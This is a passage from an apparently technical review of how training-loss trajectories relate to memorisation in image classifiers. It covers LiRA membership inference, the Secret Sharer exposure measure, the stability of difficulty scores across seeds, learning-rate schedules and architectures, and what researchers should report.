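Of the images flagged in any run, only 7.6% were flagged in all 12 at the stricter false positive rate, and 15.2% at the looser rate. Small differences in initial weights or batch order can push an image close to the threshold across it. The total number of flagged images was still growing with every additional run. The full ranking was much more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.835 between runs. Most images that were in the top 1% in one run but not in another were still in the top 6%.

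LiRA flags different images from run to run, which limits how well any feature can seem to perform when scored against it. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, an average run flagged about 1,550 images, of which 954 also appeared in a second run's list. A feature that reproduced the first list perfectly would therefore have a precision of only about 62% against the second. Short lists of the most exposed images may do better because they can avoid images near the threshold. That may be one reason LT-IQR reached a precision of 0.92 in the experiments by Pollock and colleagues, who also used less regularised networks.

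A difference of one or two percentage points between features, such as the one between LT-IQR and mean loss, could easily disappear or reverse with another seed. Comparing a feature with LiRA's ranking, or with LiRA's results averaged over several runs, would be a fairer test. However, the variation is no reassurance to someone auditing one released network, because an image that LiRA identifies in that network is exposed even if retraining would have hidden it.

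### Does stopping at the lowest test loss prevent memorisation?

In an early experiment with a language model, memorisation began before the test loss started to rise, so stopping training at the minimum would not have prevented it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, inserted the phrase "the random number is", followed by nine random digits, into a small collection of financial news and trained a network to predict each next character.

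They measured memorisation by ranking all the possible phrases of this form by the probability that the network gave them:

exposure = log₂(number of possible phrases) − log₂(rank of the inserted phrase)

With a billion possible numbers, exposure reaches its maximum of about 30 when the network assigns the inserted phrase a higher probability than any alternative. The researchers trained on only 5% of the news text so that the test loss would soon start to rise. Test loss was lowest at epoch 10, when the estimated exposure also peaked, and the inserted phrase ranked first in every later epoch. The network had therefore finished memorising the number before the test loss began to rise.

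The identity for the gap helps explain why a model can memorise a short random string with little change in the gap. Memorising nine random digits reduces the total loss by at most about 30 bits. Over the roughly 250,000 characters in 5% of a five-megabyte collection, that lowers the average training loss by about 0.0001 bits per character. The digits are also unrelated to the rest of the text, so memorising them need not make any other prediction worse.

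When a training set contains many planted label errors, the test curve can give a useful signal to stop. In the MNIST experiments by Baygorrea and Gomes, test accuracy peaked before the network had memorised more than a few of the false labels. A few rare images or isolated secrets in the training data do not produce such a peak.

Ordinary early stopping does not protect image classifiers from membership inference. Jebreel and colleagues kept the version of each baseline network with the best validation accuracy, and the LiRA attack still identified 10.3% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Test loss often reaches its lowest point before accuracy peaks, so stopping there might expose fewer images, but the experiment did not test this.

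Stopping at the lowest test loss can therefore prevent much of the memorisation that makes test predictions worse, but it does not prevent memorisation in general. In the experiments by Carlini and colleagues, weight decay reduced the later rise in test loss without reducing exposure, and dropout had no significant effect on exposure. Private training, with DP-SGD or a variant of it, reduced exposure to between 1.1 and 3.6 in the seven models trained this way. The best of them had a test loss of 1.26, compared with 1.17 for ordinary training.

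## How much does a trajectory depend on the training run and not on the example?

Whether an example is easy or hard is largely consistent across training runs. Its exact difficulty rank is much less consistent, and the shape of its loss trajectory depends heavily on the training settings. The epoch at which its loss falls can depend as much on the learning-rate schedule as on the example.

### Random seeds

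Two runs with the same settings but different seeds differ in their initial weights, the order of their batches and the random alterations to their images. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. The orange frog may share its early batches with other frogs in one run and with orange cats in another.

Early measurements suggested that forgetting is fairly consistent across training runs. Toneva and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with ten seeds and counted each example's forgetting events. The counts from two single runs had an average Pearson correlation of 0.892. When they split the ten runs into two groups of five and added up the counts in each group, the totals had a correlation of 0.976.

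The second figure is what one would expect if the differences between runs are independent noise. If single runs have a correlation of r, averages over k runs should have a correlation of

R = k·r / [1 + (k − 1)·r]

which gives 0.976 for r = 0.892 and k = 5. The same formula can be extended to more runs. The last two columns below assume that the scores are normally distributed. Forgetting counts are not, since many images have none at all, so these columns are only a rough guide.

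| Runs averaged | Correlation between two such averages | Images that switch between the easier and harder half | Overlap of the two lists of the hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.892 | 15% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.976 | 7% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.988 | 5% | 84% |
| 20 | 0.994 | 3% | 88% |

Even a correlation of 0.976 would leave nearly a quarter of the hardest 1% different between the two lists.

Direct measurements agree. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 40 times and compared many scores, including mean loss, average margin, forgetting events and EL2N. They ranked the images by each score averaged over five runs. Between two such rankings, the median image moved by 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score, or 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000. Between 5% and 20% of the images moved from one half of the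 ranking to the other.

Hard images generally varied more between runs than easy ones. Easy images also changed rank, because their scores were so close that a tiny difference moved an image past many others.

### How many runs are enough?

*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), which introduced EL2N, reports that averaging over 10 to 20 runs is enough and that further runs add little. Some later work uses fewer. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025), for example, averages EL2N over five runs. Rearranging the formula above gives the number of runs needed for a chosen correlation R:

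k = R(1 − r) / [r(1 − R)]

For R = 0.99, a score with r = 0.892 needs 12 runs, but one with r = 0.6 needs 66.

The choice of score matters too. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (Pukowski and Osmani, 2025) uses AUM because a benchmark by Seedat and colleagues found it among the most accurate and stable scores. It averages AUM over whole classes, which should cancel much of the noise in the scores of individual images.

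Combining several features of one run does not replace extra runs. Kwok and colleagues found that a single shared component explained about 85% of the variation among their scores, but rankings by that component changed about as much between sets of runs as rankings by an ordinary score. They attribute this to the remaining variation being independent between scores, but averaging would reduce independent variation. A likelier explanation is that the same chance events affect all the features of a run. If an image happens to be fitted late, its mean loss and its count of wrong predictions both go up. Kwok and colleagues also found that closely related scores, such as mean loss and mean accuracy, rose and fell together from run to run.

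The right number of runs also depends on the purpose. Averaging trajectories over runs is suitable for estimating Feldman's score, which is an average over training runs, and for finding wrong labels, which are wrong whatever the seed. Someone auditing one released network needs that network's own trajectories, because the images that LiRA can identify change with the seed.

### Learning-rate schedules

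Many image classifiers train with a high learning rate that drops suddenly at fixed epochs. Jiang and colleagues grouped CIFAR-10 images by consistency score and followed each group's training accuracy through such a schedule. Accuracy jumped when the rate dropped, and it jumped most for the images whose labels were hardest to predict from the rest of the data.

Jiang and colleagues trained networks with a stepped learning-rate schedule and with constant learning rates. At a high constant rate, the network did not fully fit the hardest images. At the lowest rate, 0.0008, it learned the exceptions alongside the regular images. Test accuracy was 95.1% with the stepped schedule and between 84.8% and 91.2% with the constant rates. They suggest that the stepped schedule's high initial rate lets a network learn the common patterns before it can fit the exceptions. If so, a low constant rate should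 also make early losses a poorer guide to false labels.

A sudden drop disturbs learning time in particular. If the network first fits hundreds of hard images within an epoch or two of the drop, their learning times are almost the same and can no longer be used to rank them. Cumulative loss can still rank these images because their losses before the drop differ.

LT-IQR is even more sensitive to the timing of the learning-rate drop, because it is high only when an image's loss decreases in the middle part of training. If the learning rate drops at epoch 80 of 100 instead of epoch 50, the images fitted at the drop go from very high LT-IQR scores to scores near zero. Their cumulative losses all rise together, so they stay near the top of the cumulative-loss ranking.

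A feature that counts over many epochs also depends less on any one stage of the schedule. In Jiang and colleagues' runs, the number of epochs with a correct prediction had a rank correlation of 0.864 with the consistency score. The correlation for the label's probability at a single epoch varied with the epoch and stayed below 0.80.

### Epochs and batch size

Training for longer barely changes a fitted example's cumulative loss but raises its mean label probability and AUM. An image fitted at epoch 40 has a mean label probability of roughly 0.6 after 100 epochs and 0.8 after 200. The order of the images may stay the same, but a cut-off chosen for one run will not suit the other.

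Toneva and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and found that the ranking of examples by number of forgetting events was very stable after 75. The ranking after 25 epochs already correlated well with the final one. The learning rate first dropped at epoch 60, which may have helped stabilise the ranking by making later forgetting rarer.

The amount of training in an epoch also depends on the batch size. With 50,000 images, a batch size of 32 gives 1,563 weight updates per epoch, and a batch size of 1,024 gives 49. If the number of updates determined when an image is fitted, fitting it would take about 32 times as many epochs with the larger batch size. Real differences are smaller, because people usually raise the learning rate with the batch size and larger batches give less noisy updates, but learning times in epochs are still not comparable between such runs. With full-batch training, even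 the order in which a network fits true and false labels reversed on one arithmetic task.

A trajectory also depends on the size of the dataset. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks on images with randomised labels or pixels. They found that a network can need fewer epochs to memorise the whole dataset as the dataset grows, even when the examples share no structure. They call this counter-intuitive, but it may be partly because a larger dataset gives more updates per epoch at a given batch size.

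### Augmentation and regularisation

A common form of augmentation pads each 32 × 32 image by four pixels on every side, cuts out a random 32 × 32 square, and mirrors the result half the time. This produces 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 versions of each image. To memorise a false label fully, the network has to fit that label to all 162 versions, so the loss should fall later than without augmentation.

Augmentation can also inflate forgetting counts. If the network classifies one augmented version of a frog image correctly and the next wrongly, a count based on training batches records a forgetting event even if the network has not changed its prediction for either version. Recording predictions on the original images avoids this.

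With ten classes, label smoothing of 0.1 sets the target probability to 0.91 for the given label and 0.01 for every other class. An example that the network fits perfectly has a margin of ln(0.91/0.01) = 4.5 and an ordinary cross-entropy loss of 0.094. But the training loss also includes the other classes, so its lowest possible value is 0.50. Someone who saves the training losses without noticing this could conclude that the network has fitted nothing well.

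Weight decay likewise limits the margins, which mainly affects AUM and the final loss. If it is strong enough to stop the model from fitting hard examples, cumulative loss also becomes a less reliable indicator of memorisation.

Moderate changes to learning rate and weight decay may not matter for coarse uses, such as choosing which easy images to discard. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* averaged EL2N over nine networks that combined three learning rates (0.05 to 0.2) with three levels of weight decay (0.0001 to 0.001). For choosing those images, this average worked as well as an average over nine networks with the best settings.

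### Other architectures

Rankings carry over fairly well between architectures when used to discard easy images. Toneva and colleagues found that a small convolutional network and an 18-layer residual network agreed reasonably well on which images were never forgotten. When they used the residual network's ranking to remove 30% of CIFAR-10, a much larger network trained on the rest still came close to its best accuracy. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, a VGG13 network reached the same accuracy whether its training data was selected using its own EL2N scores or a residual network's.

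These tests are lenient, because two quite different rankings can remove equally dispensable images. Kwok and colleagues compared scores for individual images, training residual and VGG networks of different widths and depths 20 times each. For many images, the average score differed between architectures by more than the variation between runs would explain. With most of the scores, a simple classifier could distinguish a VGG-16 from a ResNet-20 perfectly using only the eight most sensitive images. They conclude that the scores of most examples depend on the model.

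### What larger networks memorise

Feldman's score also changes with the network. *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) estimated it for residual networks with 8 to 110 layers on CIFAR-100, training 400 networks at each depth on random 70% subsets of the data. The average score rose with depth up to 20 layers, then fell slightly.

The two terms of the score explain this. The 8-layer network, trained on all the data, fitted only 66% of its training images, which limited how much it could memorise. Networks with 44 or more layers fitted essentially all of them. Beyond that depth the first term could not increase, but deeper networks still became better at predicting images they had not trained on, which lowered the average score. On ImageNet, even the largest network tested did not fit all its training images, and the average score kept rising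 with network size.

Most images had scores near 0 or near 1, which the average does not show. Both groups grew with depth, and fewer images fell in between. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100 images by how their scores changed with depth, ignoring changes smaller than a set tolerance.

| Tolerance | Roughly constant | Rising | Falling | Rising, then falling | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
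| 0.05 | 24.3% | 17.5% | 14.5% | 31.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.10 | 39.5% | 29.8% | 10.5% | 18.7% | 1.6% |

The abstract reports that larger networks memorise most examples less, but these counts do not support that for CIFAR-100. Even with the smaller tolerance, the falling and the peaked groups together make up only 46%. The counts are also uncertain, because only about 120 of the 400 networks had not trained on a given image, so a score can easily be off by 0.05.

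Images with constant scores were mostly easy, and few networks memorised them. Images with falling or peaked scores were typically hard but correctly labelled. A small network may be unable to fit such an image, a medium one fits it by memorising it, and a large one can predict its label from the other images. Images with rising scores were often mislabelled or ambiguous, such as a sunflower with a bee on it. A larger network fits the false label more reliably when it trains on the image, and is more likely to predict the true class when it does not.

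Distillation mainly affected images whose memorisation scores rose with network depth. Lukasik and colleagues trained a 32-layer network to imitate the outputs of a 110-layer one. Of the images that it memorised less than an ordinarily trained 32-layer network did, 97% were of this kind. Its training accuracy was lower than the ordinary network's (95% against 98%), but its test accuracy was higher (73% against 69%).

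### Why trajectory features can miss these changes

A feature such as mean loss measures how long a network takes to fit an image. Larger networks usually fit everything sooner, including false labels, so the feature can move in the opposite direction to Feldman's score.

Suppose a shallow network fits a mislabelled image in half its runs, at epoch 150 of 200, and a deep one always fits it at epoch 80. Neither predicts the false label without training on the image. If the label's probability jumps from 0 to 1 when the network fits the image, its mean over training, averaged across runs, is 0.125 for the shallow network and 0.6 for the deep one. Feldman's memorisation score is higher for the deep network, at 1 rather than 0.5, even though the higher mean probability makes the image seem easier and less memorised.

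Lukasik and colleagues tested the mean label probability and prediction depth, the earliest layer from which the network's predictions for an image stay the same. Neither measure had the two peaks of Feldman's score. The mean probability also did not decrease systematically with network depth for any group of images, although it should have for those that deeper networks memorised more.

The missing peaks matter when the feature is used to count memorised images or to compare networks of different sizes. They are not a problem for ranking images within one network, since stretching a scale leaves the order unchanged. Ranking the images separately within each network removes the general speed-up, but also any information about whether one network memorises more overall.

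Scores can also disagree within a single network. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* found no visible correlation between EL2N at epoch 20 and the published memorisation scores of 1,015 CIFAR-100 images. Cumulative loss correlated much better with memorisation scores across all of CIFAR-100, as described earlier. One early epoch contains less information than a full trajectory, and the 1,015 images may not have been representative.

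More training runs cannot correct this kind of disagreement between measures. For example, the random-label accuracy that Becker and colleagues measured is highly repeatable but almost unrelated to Feldman's score.

### Pretrained networks

A pretrained network can already recognise many of the shapes and textures that a new task requires. If it has a new output layer, its losses still start near the logarithm of the number of classes, but most can fall close to zero during the first epoch. Fine-tuning may then last only a few epochs, so the trajectories are very short.

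With three epochs, an example can have at most one forgetting event. LT-IQR, computed with linear interpolation, becomes half the difference between the highest and lowest loss, so one unlucky epoch can determine it. Measuring the losses several times per epoch gives a longer trajectory but requires extra forward passes.

The evidence on whether the features still work in fine-tuning is mixed. Mean label probability worked well in Swayamdipta and colleagues' fine-tuned language model, at least for errors planted among easy examples, but Daga and Ramu found no detectable benefit from using forgetting events to choose training examples. The main comparisons of cumulative loss with Feldman's score, and of LT-IQR with LiRA, used networks trained from scratch. Their figures may not apply to fine-tuning, especially since LiRA found far fewer images with transfer learning.

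A fine-tuning trajectory also cannot show what the network memorised during pretraining. An image that was in the pretraining data may have a low loss from the start, just as a typical image does.

### What to record and report

Anyone publishing scores based on trajectories should report the architecture, optimiser, batch size, number of epochs, strength of weight decay and label smoothing, and full learning-rate schedule, including the epoch of every drop. They should also say whether they computed the losses on original or augmented images, saved them during the updates or after each epoch, and used the given label or a smoothed one. Saving the margins as well takes little space and makes it possible to compute AUM and forgetting events later.

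Estimating r takes at least two complete runs with different seeds, and the formula above then gives the number of runs needed for a chosen level of stability. If the result is a short list of suspicious images, the overlap between the lists from separate runs is more informative than a correlation over the whole dataset. The same applies when a ranking decides which images get a measurement that takes more compute. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), for instance, estimates memorisation by retraining, but only for the hardest 5% of training examples.

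The scores also need a test against known errors. One could give 500 of 50,000 images a random false label, keep the same 500 in every run, and report how many of them the method finds. If it finds 90%, the standard error from the choice of images is about 1.3 percentage points. A second set should contain plausible mistakes, such as cats labelled as dogs, which are harder to find.
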